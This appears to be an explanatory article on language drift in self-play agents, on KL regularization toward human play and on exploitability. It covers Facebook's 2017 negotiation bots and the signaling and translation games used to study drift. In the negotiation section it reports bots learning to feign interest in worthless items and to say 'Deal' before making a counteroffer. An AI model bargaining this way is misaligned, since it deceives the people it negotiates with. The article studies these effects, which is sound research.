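# Language drift in self-play, and whether staying close to human play protects agents from exploitation

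## What are self-play, language drift and exploitation?

Self-play trains an artificial agent with or against copies of itself, either the current version or earlier ones. It has been used to train programs that beat the best human players at chess, Go and poker. Self-play can work without human examples, which becomes a problem when the agent has to deal with people. Agents that talk with copies of themselves can develop a language that people cannot follow, which researchers call language drift. In games, they can also settle into habits that no human partner shares. Exploitation is a separate problem, in which another player finds a weakness in the agent's behavior and profits from it.

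One remedy for drift is to penalize the agent for departing from a model of human behavior. The planning method piKL does this, and it was part of Cicero, an agent that plays the negotiation board game Diplomacy. Whether this penalty also protects an agent from exploitation depends a good deal on who is trying to exploit it. Stating that question precisely requires some terms from game theory and statistics.

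### Policies and where they come from

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The actions are moves for a chess program and words for a language model. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error to increase its reward. In a game, the reward also depends on what the other players do, so the agent needs partners to practice with. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as practicing with copies or past versions of the agent. This provides an unlimited supply of partners, who get better as the agent does.

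An imitation policy is instead trained on records of human play. Researchers collect situations and the choices people made in them, then train a model to give those choices the highest probability it can. Papers often call this behavioral cloning. The training doesn't use reward, so the policy learns common human mistakes as well as common human skills. When researchers hold such a policy fixed and penalize an agent for moving away from it, they call the fixed policy an anchor policy.

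### A guarantee that holds for two opponents

A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given set of other players. Against someone who always plays rock, the best response is to always play paper. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each policy is a best response to the others, so no player can score higher by changing only their own policy. Rock-paper-scissors has one equilibrium, in which both players choose each move a third of the time.

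Rock-paper-scissors is also a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that one player wins exactly what the other loses. Equilibrium is especially valuable in these games because an agent that plays its half of an equilibrium is guaranteed a minimum average score against any opponent. The opponent's half is a best response to the agent's, and because the opponent's gain is the agent's loss, no other policy can push the agent's score lower. This minimum is the value of the game, and it is the same at every equilibrium. In a balanced game, where neither side has an advantage, the value is zero, so the agent does not lose on average to anyone.

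*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that principled self-play algorithms converge to a minimax equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. With enough computing power and memory, they can therefore in principle solve any finite game of this kind.

In self-play, an agent that learns only to beat its latest copy at rock-paper-scissors will cycle endlessly from rock to paper to scissors and back. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which documents a software library for research on games, describes a classic solution called fictitious play. Each player responds to the average of the opponent's past policies, and in two-player zero-sum games those averages approach an equilibrium. A large neural network that stops training after a few weeks reaches only an approximate equilibrium.

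### Why cooperation breaks the guarantee

In some situations, players gain by acting together. When two drivers meet on a narrow road, they pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Each arrangement is an equilibrium. It is also a convention, one of several equally good ways of coordinating, and it works only if the others follow it too. Self-play will settle on one of the two, and nothing in the reward favors the one that local people use. A car that learned to keep left among its own copies passes them safely every time, but it collides with the first human driver who keeps right. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) make the same point in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* about a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which needs to follow the human convention rather than its own solution.

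If an agent plans for the other player to play perfectly, that player's mistakes can't hurt it in a competitive game, but they can hurt it badly in a cooperative one. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, the agent prepares for the worst and picks a branch that should earn it 3, but the human errs and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative tree, the agent picks a branch worth 8 if its partner also chooses well, but the human errs and both of them get 1, the worst result available.

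An equilibrium can be a poor outcome for every player. DiGiovanni and Zell (2021), in *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch rabbits alone. Hunting stag together is an equilibrium, but both hunting rabbits is also one, even though it yields a fraction of the reward, because a hunter who switched to stag alone would catch nothing.

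The two-player guarantee does not cover Diplomacy. The game is zero-sum, but it has seven players, and two of them can gain by working together at the expense of the other five. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, even infinite computing power and memory would not restore the guarantee in games that involve cooperation, because there may be arbitrarily many ways to cooperate and people use only a few of them. In their example, an agent that learned to communicate from scratch by talking only to copies of itself would almost certainly not arrive at English.

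### Three kinds of language drift

Many agents start as models that already write English, and later training for reward pulls them away from it, as happened to Facebook's negotiation bots in 2017. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, argue that we should expect this when the reward depends only on whether the task got done. Their example is an agent that has to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion". With no constraint on its language, it might send "floopy globber". If its messages have to be good English but can mean anything, it might send a remark about democracy. It sends something like "a pair of elephants and a large feline" only when both grammar and meaning count.

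*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) divides language drift into three types. It uses a game in which a speaker describes one of two pictures and a listener has to pick the right one.

Structural drift is the loss of fluency and grammar. For example, one speaker ended up repeating the word "camping" over and over. Semantic drift is a change in what words refer to. Another speaker came to use "tree" for the ground in an otherwise readable sentence.

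Pragmatic drift is harder to spot because a message can be grammatical and true, yet carry an extra meaning that the partners have learned from adapting to each other. In one case the speaker produced "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, so a person could only guess which one was meant. The listener that had learned alongside the speaker picked correctly, perhaps because the phrase had come to mean that Mike's hat was yellow or to signal something about the brightness of the pixels. Lazaridou and colleagues consider pragmatic drift the most severe of the three types. It is also the hardest to measure automatically, since that would require knowing how a human would interpret each message. They instead approximate it by subtracting the speaker's success rate with people from its success rate with its own listener.

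The term is still used for current systems. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, apply it to the odd and sometimes illegible text that language models produce when they reason step by step before answering. In this setting, the model may have no conversation partner.

### Measuring the distance from human behavior

Researchers usually express distance from human behavior as a KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions P and Q over a set of words, the formula is:

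D(P‖Q) = the sum, over every word w, of P(w) × ln( P(w) / Q(w) )

The result is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q usually changes the result, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense.

Take a vocabulary of two words, "sofa" and "couch". People use each half the time. After some training for reward, an agent says "sofa" 99% of the time and "couch" 1% of the time. With the agent's distribution first:

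D(agent‖human) = 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64

With the human distribution first:

D(human‖agent) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61

The gap widens if the agent drops "couch" altogether. D(agent‖human) then rises only to about 0.69, while D(human‖agent) goes to infinity. This happens because each logarithm is weighted by how often the first-named party says the word. When the agent comes first, a word it never says adds nothing to the sum. When people come first, a word they often say and the agent never says adds an infinite amount. If people instead say "couch" 1% of the time and the agent says it half the time, the two divergences swap values.

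D(agent‖human) heavily penalizes behavior that people almost never show, but it is fairly lenient toward an agent that uses only a narrow part of the human range. piKL uses this direction, and the agent loses λ points of reward for each unit of divergence from the anchor policy. A larger λ keeps play more human-like but leaves the agent less freedom to pursue reward. D(human‖agent) heavily penalizes the loss of behavior that is common among people. Sullivan and Koller define language drift as this divergence, averaged over the prompts a model might receive. An agent that answered everything with one common English phrase could look moderately human by piKL's measure and very far from human by theirs, so a theorem about one direction does not automatically apply to the other.

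Neither direction measures what a listener understands. A speaker can stay close to human word choice, with sentences a person could easily have written, such as "Mike has a hat", while its partner takes the words to mean something else.

### Exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, exploitability measures how far a policy falls below the floor that equilibrium play would secure. Write v for the value of the game to the player in question, and u(π, σ) for that player's average score when it uses policy π and its opponent uses σ. Then:

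exploitability of π = v − (the lowest u(π, σ) that any opponent policy σ can force)

Someone who plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, is exploitable by a quarter of a point per round. The best response is to always play paper, which wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and ties the rest. Someone who always plays rock is exploitable by a full point per round. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) computes this loss for each of the two seats and reports the average.

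They also point out that the measure fails to account for how hard an agent's flaws are to find. A strong chess program with one obscure losing line and a program that resigns on the first move are equally exploitable, since a perfect opponent beats both every time.

In large games, nobody can compute a best response exactly. One version of poker has around 10^160 decision points. Researchers can instead freeze the agent, which turns the game into an ordinary single-player learning problem, and train an opponent, called an adversary, to beat it. The adversary's winnings are a lower limit on the agent's exploitability. If it fails to win, a better adversary might still succeed.

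With more than two players, exploitability is harder to interpret. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the most that any one player could gain by switching policy while the others keep theirs. By that definition, a population of cars that all keep left has an exploitability of zero, but any one of them will still crash into a human who keeps right.

### Three exposures

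An agent that works among people can come to grief in three ways, and they call for different kinds of protection.

Miscoordination with ordinary people happens when the person and the agent follow different conventions. Neither intends harm, and usually both lose by it. Language models still have this problem. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* that pairs of people and pairs of models each develop efficient shorthand in a communication game, while mixed pairs do not.

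A person trying to exploit an agent has only a limited number of games to learn from, and tries the kinds of tricks that occur to people. For instance, a player might notice that the agent believes every promise of support, and start making promises they plan to break.

A trained adversary can play a huge number of games against a frozen copy of the agent and keep whatever works, including moves no person would think of. Language models can be exploited this way too. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), a small model learned to exploit a much larger frozen one in a bargaining game.

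In a two-player zero-sum game, the same protection works against both trained and human exploiters. If an agent's exploitability is zero, no human can beat it on average, because exploitability is measured against the worst possible opponent. In other games, an agent can be safe from exploitation and still be a bad partner for people. In the usual version of the Stag Hunt, a hunter who always goes for rabbits needs no help, so no partner can hurt it, but it leaves anyone who hunts stag without the help they need.

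Human-like play has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It matches what ordinary partners expect, but an agent that stays close to it is likely to share some human weaknesses. Other people may be good at spotting these because they have seen them before. An agent that holds up against people trying to trick it has been tested only on the tricks they tried.

DiGiovanni and Zell found a similar split in the theory of learning in games. Researchers ask separately whether an algorithm does well against some target class of opponents, whether it does well with copies of itself, and whether it is safe against any opponent. DiGiovanni and Zell write that meeting one of these standards is not especially hard, at least when the other players' preferences are known, but that meeting several at once is difficult.

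## What did the first negotiation bots learn by bargaining with each other?

Facebook's negotiation bots are probably the most famous case of language drift, largely because news outlets reported in 2017 that the company had shut them down for inventing a language. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained the bots to haggle in English, first by imitating people and then by practicing for points. They tested each version on people they had told to expect a human partner.

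### Books, hats and balls

Two players see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls, and have to agree in writing on who gets what. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 over the whole pool. Every item is worth something to at least one player and some are worth something to both, so the two can't both score 10. Both score zero if they give up, which they may do after ten turns, or if they enter different versions of the deal at the end.

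The players' tastes usually differ, so some splits leave both fairly happy. To find one, a player has to reveal what they value, which also weakens their bargaining position. The game is not zero-sum, so equilibrium play lacks the guarantee it has in poker.

Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 human dialogues from crowd workers, paying them 15 cents a dialogue plus 5 cents for a maximum score. The dialogues averaged 6.6 turns of about eight words each. Just over 80% ended in a deal, and players averaged 6.0 points.

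The imitation policy was a recurrent neural network that predicted each word of a dialogue from one player's item values and the words so far. Another part of the network predicted the final split from the finished dialogue. Because the network learned to predict both players' words, it could also simulate a human partner.

The model wrote fluent English but bargained badly. In *Deal of No Deal?*, slides by Lewis, Yarats and colleagues for a talk at Stanford, it replies "Sounds good to me!" to a partner who demands everything. This is partly because there are only a few ways to agree and many ways to make a counteroffer, so a sentence of agreement often has a higher probability than any particular counteroffer.

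### Training for points

The next step was self-play. Copies of the imitation model bargained with each other, and an algorithm called REINFORCE adjusted the learner after each dialogue according to its score. If the score beat the running average, every word the learner had sent became more likely in future. If it fell short, every word became less likely. For a word at position t in a dialogue of T words, the adjustment is proportional to:

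γ^(T − t) × (r − μ)

Here r is the learner's score, μ is the running average and γ is 0.95, so later words count for more. If the average is 5 and a dialogue ends with 9 points, the last word gets a weight of 4 and a word 20 places earlier gets about 1.4. If the talks fail, the last word gets −5. The formula weights words that helped and words that just happened to be there the same way, and it has no term that rewards English. As Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, said in an interview quoted by the fact-checking site Snopes, "There was no reward to sticking to English language."

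When both copies learned at once, they stopped using normal English. In a sample from the Stanford slides, one bot keeps sending "balls have zero to me to me to me", with the last two words repeated several more times. The other answers with lines like "i can i i everything else" and a long row of full stops. Neither bot's messages change much between turns.

This is structural drift, since the grammar has gone. It's harder to tell whether the messages still meant anything. Batra suggested that repetition could work as counting, so that saying "the" five times might ask for five copies of an item, but he was giving an illustration, not decoding the transcript. In Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017), a reprint of an Atlantic article, a Facebook spokesperson says that conversations like this sometimes still ended in deals. That is weak evidence that the messages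 carried meaning, because two copies of one model could also settle on the same split through shared tendencies, without learning anything from each other's messages.

In Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017), the linguist Mark Liberman thought it reasonable to call the bots' system a language in the loose sense that machine language is one. He doubted that it had the word and sentence structure of a human language, but noted that there was too little information to tell.

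### Freezing the partner

Lewis and colleagues made two changes to keep the bots speaking English. First, they trained only one copy and kept its partner fixed as the original imitation model, so the two could no longer develop a code by adapting to each other. Second, after every four reinforcement learning updates, they made one supervised update that trained the learner to predict human dialogue.

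The supervised update trains the model to predict human words, which reduces the KL divergence D(human‖agent). piKL uses the opposite direction, D(agent‖human). There is also no explicit λ to set how strongly the agent is held to human play. That strength depends instead on the ratio of one supervised update in five and on the step sizes of the two kinds of update.

The changes kept the drift small, at least as measured by perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty about the next word as a number of equally likely choices. On unseen human dialogues, perplexity rose from 5.47 for the imitation model to 5.86 after reinforcement learning. Taking logarithms, this is an increase in D(human‖agent) of about 0.07 per word, compared with a divergence of 1.61 for the agent that said "sofa" 99% of the time.

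Freezing the partner does not seem to be enough by itself. In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) used Facebook's code to retrain word-by-word bots on the same game, keeping the partner frozen but leaving out the supervised updates. People then rated from 1 to 5 whether their partner had shown reasonable human behavior. Human partners averaged 4.6, the imitation bot 3.8, and the bot trained to earn points for itself 1.7. That bot tended to pick an offer and keep repeating one sentence, such as "i need the ball". A frozen partner can't help invent a code, but it can still concede to a repetitive message that would irritate a person.

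### The shutdown that didn't happen

Facebook's June 2017 post announcing the research mentioned that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating" when both were learning during training. By the end of July, this had become a story about engineers shutting down a machine they no longer understood. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) collected some of the coverage, including a British tabloid that asked whether machines were taking over and an Australian broadcaster that referred to an "artificial intelligence emergency".

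Lewis told Snopes there had been no panic and the project was still running. In some experiments the bots weren't using English words as people do, so the team stopped those experiments and changed the training. Lewis said that by the headlines' standard, every AI researcher has been "shutting down AI" whenever they stop a job on a machine. Batra objected to the same confusion in a July 31 post, quoted by the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, and called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible".

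The researchers made the change because they wanted bots that could talk to people, as Lewis explained in a remark quoted by The Independent. The Register got the main point right, but its account of a "software bug" that the researchers found and fixed is a little misleading, because the program did what it was rewarded for, and the reward left out something the researchers wanted. Many retellings also got the order of events wrong. Facebook had described the drift and the remedy together in June, weeks before the alarm.

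### Harder bargaining, fewer deals

Lewis and colleagues called their second way to make the bots bargain harder rollouts. Before sending a message, the bot generates ten candidates. For each one, it simulates the rest of the conversation five times, playing both sides itself, and averages the points it would earn. It then sends the candidate with the highest average. Rollouts need no further training, so they work with either the imitation model or the reinforcement learning (RL) model.

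The table lists the bot's average score first and its partner's second. A failed negotiation counts as zero except in the column for agreed deals.

| Bot | Against the imitation model | Against people | Against people, agreed deals only | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 6.2 to 7.6 | 76.5% |
| RL | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 6.4 to 7.5 | 67.3% |
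| Rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 7.1 to 7.4 | 72.1% |
| RL + rollouts | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 8.0 to 7.1 | 57.2% |

In deals that both sides agreed to, people scored an average of 1.4 points more than the imitation bot, which copied human behavior. They did this through ordinary bargaining, with no practice against the bot and no reason to suspect they were facing one.

With RL and rollouts combined, the bot scored more than its partner, but its average score was slightly below the imitation bot's, at 4.6 against 4.7. The average is roughly the score in agreed deals multiplied by the share of talks that reach a deal, which gives 8.0 × 0.572 ≈ 4.6 for RL with rollouts and 6.4 × 0.673 ≈ 4.3 for RL alone. Compared with the imitation bot, the bot using RL with rollouts scored about 30% more per deal but closed a quarter fewer deals. If it had closed as many deals as the imitation bot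 while still averaging 8.0 per deal, its overall average would have been about 6.1.

Lewis and colleagues describe these results as goal-based methods outperforming imitation. The goal-based bots did have larger margins over their human partners, but only the one using rollouts without reinforcement learning scored more points than the imitation bot. Most of the change in the toughest bot's margin came from its human partners scoring less, with their average falling from 5.8 to 4.2.

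In one example from the slides, a bot answers every proposal by saying it will take the balls and the hat. It does this four times, and its human partner asks "Are you reading what I am saying?" before giving up. People earned nothing by walking away, but they often preferred that to giving in.

As the bots became tougher, the imitation model conceded, and the share of its talks that ended in a deal rose from 87.9% to 94.4%, while the share with people fell. Training and simulation both used this model in place of a person, so they gave little warning that people might walk away.

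Some negotiations may have failed only because of clerical errors, since Lewis and colleagues counted a negotiation as failed if the two sides entered different splits. Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) later studied the same game in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*. They found mismatched entries in nearly 30% of conversations, mostly because the bot or the person made a mistake, and corrected them by hand. Such errors could have lowered all four agreement rates, but they don't obviously explain why the toughest bot had the lowest rate.

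The RL bot had trained against one frozen opponent, the imitation model, which makes it close to a trained adversary, although it was rewarded for its own points and not for its opponent's losses. The first column shows that the imitation model scored 5.5 against a copy of itself but 4.2 against the RL bot. The imitation model was closer to human language than the RL bot by perplexity, but this gave it little protection from exploitation by an opponent that had practiced against it.

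### Feigned interest

The bots that pursued points also came up with a bargaining trick. In Lewis and colleagues' printed example, the pool holds four books, two hats and a ball. To the bot, each hat is worth 5 points and the other items are worth nothing. To the person, each book is worth 1 point, each hat 2 and the ball 2.

The bot opens by offering the ball in exchange for everything else, including four books it has no use for. The person refuses. The bot then says it needs the hats and the person can have the rest, and the person accepts. The bot scores 10 and the person 6. If they had taken one hat each, with the books and ball going to the person, the bot would have scored 5 and the person 8. By giving up the books, the bot appears to make a concession but loses no points.

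Lewis and colleagues write that their agents learned to deceive "without any explicit human design". Reinforcement learning makes a message more likely if it tends to precede a high score, and rollouts select a message if high scores follow it in simulation. Both methods can favor a large opening demand followed by a concession that loses the agent few points.

It's less clear how much the bots understood what they were doing. Lewis and colleagues note that deceiving someone requires a person to form a hypothesis about what the other believes, but the two training methods can produce this pattern without a separate model of the partner's beliefs. They found numerous cases but give no count, and they don't compare how often people or the imitation bot opened the same way. In the printed example, the bot asks for things it doesn't need and leaves the person to assume it wants them, without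 stating anything false.

The bots did all of this in fluent English. The supervised updates favor sentences that people would write, and asking for the books and the hats is ordinary. The request was misleading because of how the bot privately valued the books. The human data carried some information about honesty, because the model saw each player's values and the players were generally honest. A deceptive message therefore tended to have a lower probability under the imitation model, but the bot could still choose it if it earned enough points. Training a bot to write like a person does not ensure that it is honest, and Cicero's developers later had to treat honesty as a separate problem.

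Another habit came closer to drift in meaning. The bot with both methods sometimes began a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counteroffer, which annoyed people. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the model predicted such offers would be accepted because, in the human dialogues, these phrases usually come at the end, when partners rarely go on negotiating. The bot was using English words for agreement to close a deal that the other side had not yet agreed to.

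### Separating strategy from wording

One way to keep reward from damaging language is to apply it to something other than the choice of each word. Yarats and Lewis tried this at Facebook within months. In *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (2017), their model first learns a representation of what a message does, based on the sentences and actions that follow it, and handles the wording separately. Self-play could then improve the bot's decisions without pulling it away from human language.

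A system built by He and colleagues made the division more explicit. Hand-written rules turn each incoming message into a short code for the move it makes, so "How about $150?" becomes propose(price=150). A second component chooses the next move in the same code. A third finds a sentence that a person once used for that move in a similar context, and fills in the new price. Reinforcement learning changes only the second component, so the wording still comes from people.

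They tested this on Facebook's game and on a new one, in which a buyer and a seller haggle over real items advertised on Craigslist. The word-by-word bots' language degenerated there too. Three sentences made up 81.6% of everything sent by the bot trained to maximize its own gain, and two others, trained for fairness and for long conversations, used only three sentences each. The bots that learned at the level of moves stayed coherent. On Facebook's game, the one trained for its own points scored 2.8 for human-likeness, against 1.7 for its word-by-word counterpart.

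It still reached a deal with people in only 38% of its negotiations on Facebook's game, compared with 33% for the word-by-word bot and 78% for pairs of people. It had learned to make an offer and refuse to change it. He and colleagues traced this to the practice partner, an imitation model that often agreed after a few turns of insistence, whereas people became annoyed. A hybrid bot that predicted the type of move from human data and used hand-written rules to make small concessions reached deals 72% of the time, with an average of 5.2 points for each side.

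### A partner that always gives in

Repairing the language thus did not solve the bargaining problem. Chawla and colleagues argue that the training method causes it. Since about 80% of the human dialogues end in agreement, a model that imitates them tends to agree to almost anything. In one of their examples, the imitation model accepts two books that are worth nothing to it and gives up a hat worth 7 points and three balls worth 1 point each. A bot that practices against such a partner never learns that stubbornness can prevent a deal.

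Two copies of the resulting bot show the problem clearly. They repeat their demands until time runs out, and average about 1.1 points each.

Chawla and colleagues tried two remedies. One changed the reward so that the bot lost three quarters of a point for every point of difference between the two scores, whichever side was ahead. Under this rule, an 8–0 deal is worth 2 to the winner, and a 6–6 deal is worth 6. The other kept the selfish reward but changed the practice partner. They froze a bot that had already learned to bargain selfishly and trained a new bot against it. Any dialogue that reached 20 messages counted as a failure and gave both bots zero points, so the new bot risked scoring nothing if it refused to compromise with this partner.

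Each bot then had about 100 conversations with people. The standard selfish bot, trained against the imitation model, had 19.8% of its negotiations end in a walkaway, compared with 9.7% for the selfish bot trained against a selfish partner. The second bot's human partners also earned more, averaging 6.2 points compared with 4.7. For the bots with the fairness reward, only 5% to 6% of negotiations ended in a walkaway. The bots' own scores did not differ significantly, so the clearest benefits of training against a selfish partner were more deals and higher scores for the people.

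Chawla and colleagues' result complicates the case for human-like practice partners. Practicing with a selfish partner prepared a bot better for bargaining with people than practicing with an imitation model did, even though the selfish partner bargained less like the people in the data. The imitation model learned from human dialogues that mostly went well and included few examples of how people respond to a bot that won't compromise.

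Even the better partner stayed fixed during training. Chawla and colleagues also tried training a bot against a variety of partners, so that it could learn when to press and when to concede, but training became unstable once the partner was no longer fixed.

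## Why does reward for successful communication not preserve meaning?

The negotiation bots kept to English only while their developers froze the practice partner and kept training on human dialogues. Other researchers then used simpler games, in which every message has a known correct meaning, to measure how reward changes what words mean. Most of this work dates from 2019 to 2021 and used recurrent networks that are tiny by current standards, but it explains how an agent can get better at communicating with its partner while its words lose their ordinary meanings.

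### Swapping two words

Suppose a speaker sees a cup, a key or a shoe and sends one word to a listener, who can't see the object and has to guess which it is. Both score a point if the listener is right. If both use the words' English meanings, they score every time. If both swap the meanings of "cup" and "key", they still score every time, but an English speaker who takes over as listener will be right only about the shoe.

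There are six ways to pair three words with three objects. All six earn full reward, but only one matches English. With ten words and ten objects, there are more than 3.6 million possible pairings.

This is a version of the signaling game that the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, write the expected reward in such games as:

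the sum, over every o, m and a, of p(o) × I(m | o) × E(a | m) × R(o, a)

Here o is what the speaker sees, m is the message and a is the listener's action. I and E are the policies of the speaker and the listener. The reward R depends on o and a but not on m, so relabeling the messages in both policies reorders the terms of the sum without changing the total. English therefore earns the same reward as any other consistent code. Sullivan and Koller have since proved a related result for reasoning models, which is that reward for correct answers alone puts no upper limit on drift.

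Agents can succeed even when their messages aren't about objects. *Towards More Human-Like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) describes agents that kept succeeding at a picture game after researchers replaced the pictures with noise. The agents had been signaling low-level details of the images.

### How a pair slides into the wrong code

The swap shows that agents can score well without English, but not that agents who start with English will abandon it. If both agents already use every word correctly, their reward is at its maximum, and either one loses points by changing alone. In this game, at least, drift can happen only if the agents start out using some words incorrectly.

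Jacob and colleagues worked out how imperfect. In their smallest game there are two pictures and two commands, "push red" and "push blue". Let s be the probability that the speaker sends the correct English command, and l the probability that the listener reacts to it as an English speaker would. The pair succeeds when both are right or both are wrong:

chance of success = s × l + (1 − s) × (1 − l)

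Training changes s at a rate proportional to l − ½, and l at a rate proportional to s − ½, so each agent adapts to the other's current habits. If s + l starts below 1, the pair ends up with the fully swapped code. For example, a listener that starts at l = 0.7 understands English fairly well. But if it is paired with a speaker that starts at s = 0.2, it will learn to push the blue button on hearing "push red", because the speaker starts further below chance than the listener starts above it.

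A large vocabulary contains many words that an agent has only partly learned, and these are the most likely to drift. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) trained agents to describe 3,125 possible objects in a made-up language. They had to limit the initial lessons to ten objects, because agents taught with more kept using the language correctly when they played the game, which left no drift to study.

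Reward can also favor one particular change of meaning. Jacob and colleagues used a strategy game called MiniRTS, in which one agent gives written commands and another carries them out. Spearmen are slightly stronger than swordsmen, so an agent that trains spearmen when told to train swordsmen does unexpectedly well. Jacob and colleagues suggest that this advantage is why the word for swordsman shifted in meaning more than the words for other units.

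### Human examples before self-play

Some researchers hoped to let agents invent a language and then translate it into a human one. *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) compared this with having agents learn from examples of the target language first and then practice with each other. Agents did better with the second approach in both a signaling game with symbolic objects and a game in which the listener picks the described photograph out of ten.

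The cup and key example helps explain the result. Suppose a pair of agents has invented the swapped code and then sees a human example in which "cup" means the cup. The listener corrects that word but still takes "key" to mean the cup as well, leaving no word for the key. Lowe and colleagues found this kind of collision in a game with ten words. Agents that first learned a few of the words from examples avoided it, and they filled in the remaining words sensibly through self-play.

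But starting with human examples was not enough to stop the language from drifting. In the photograph game, agents that got all their examples first and then only self-play did much worse than agents that alternated between the two. For the alternating agents, each round of self-play usually lowered performance in English, and the next round of examples raised it by more than it had fallen. Freezing the speaker during self-play helped slightly.

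### Grammar without meaning

Lee and colleagues built a game in which they could check every sentence. One agent translates a French image caption into English, and a second translates the English into German. The first agent's reward is the log-probability that the second assigns to the correct German caption. Both agents first learned translation from transcripts of talks, so their messages to each other start out in English.

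The table gives their BLEU scores, which measure how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human reference. The language model in the last two rows learned from Wikipedia articles.

| Training in the game | French to English | French to German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| First agent frozen | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Reward for the German only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| German reward + image reward | 14.2 | 26.2 |
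| German reward + language-model reward | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| All three rewards | 23.7 | 27.9 |

Training only the second agent raised the German score by 6.1 points. Letting the first agent change too added another 2.1 points but lowered the English score by nearly 15. Agents that stayed closer to English produced better German, so drift in this game seems to reflect a poor search for a code rather than the discovery of an efficient one.

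The first agent learned by REINFORCE, the same policy-gradient method as the negotiation bots. A common word like "the" receives little reward because it does little to help the second agent choose its German words. The first agent used fewer common words and repeated others. Across the development set, it used more distinct words than before the game (3,197 compared with 2,867), but fewer in each sentence (9.2 compared with 12.0). For an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, it wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table table" and then "table" four more times. The second agent still produced the German for "an older man".

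Another agent used "punk" to mean "child" in 15 of the 35 captions whose human translation contained "child", although nothing in the training data linked the two words. This is an example of the word-swap argument in a real vocabulary.

Lee and colleagues added two fixed judges to the reward:

reward = ln p(German | message) + β₁ × ln p(message) + β₂ × ln p(image | message)

The second term comes from a language model and measures how plausible the message is as English. The third comes from a model that matches captions to pictures. If the agents swapped "cup" and "key", the language model's score would hardly change, because a sentence about a key on a table is about as likely as one about a cup. But the picture model would match the sentence to the wrong picture, and the agents can't retrain it to fit their code.

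Counts of individual words fit this explanation. When the human translation contained "to", the agent trained on German alone also produced it 22% of the time, and the agent with the language-model reward did so 55% of the time. But the language-model reward raised recall of nouns only from 38% to 39%, and recall of adjectives fell from 32% to 21%. Adding the picture reward raised these to 43% and 33%.

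The agent with only the language-model judge also wrote slightly more probable English than the agent with both judges, but its translations were further from the human ones, so someone who measured only fluency would have picked the wrong agent.

Pictures can preserve the meaning of words like "child" or "jacket", but it's hard to see what image would do the same for "promise". The picture reward alone also did little for the English score, partly because BLEU depends heavily on surface form.

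### Passing the language through generations

Lu and colleagues wanted a method that needs neither pictures nor a separate judge. Seeded iterated learning starts from agents trained on human language and repeats these steps:

1. Copy the current agents, called students, to make teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on task reward for a limited time (4,000 steps in the translation game).
3. Have the teacher speaker produce messages for the training examples.
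4. Train the student speaker to imitate those messages for a short time (200 steps).
5. Train the student listener on task reward for 300 steps with the new speaker held fixed, then start again from the students.

The method draws on research into how human languages evolve. When learners see only a limited sample of a language, they learn its regular patterns more easily than its exceptions, so the language becomes more regular as it passes from one generation to the next. Lu and colleagues get a similar effect by stopping the student's imitation of the teacher early. In most rounds, an English language model assigned higher probability to the student's sentences than to the teacher's. When they stopped the cycle and continued with ordinary reward training, the English deteriorated quickly.

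Drift also appeared in Lee and colleagues' translation game when REINFORCE was replaced with a training method that estimates how each word affects the reward. Reward alone raised the German score from 15.7 to 27.1 but lowered the English score from 29.4 to 14.5. Seeded iterated learning reached 28.3 in German and kept English at 29.4. Mixing reward with continued training on human translations, which Lowe and colleagues call supervised self-play, did nearly as well with a moderate weight on the human data, scoring 27.4 in German and 29.7 in English. A heavier weight improved English slightly but lowered the German score to 24.6.

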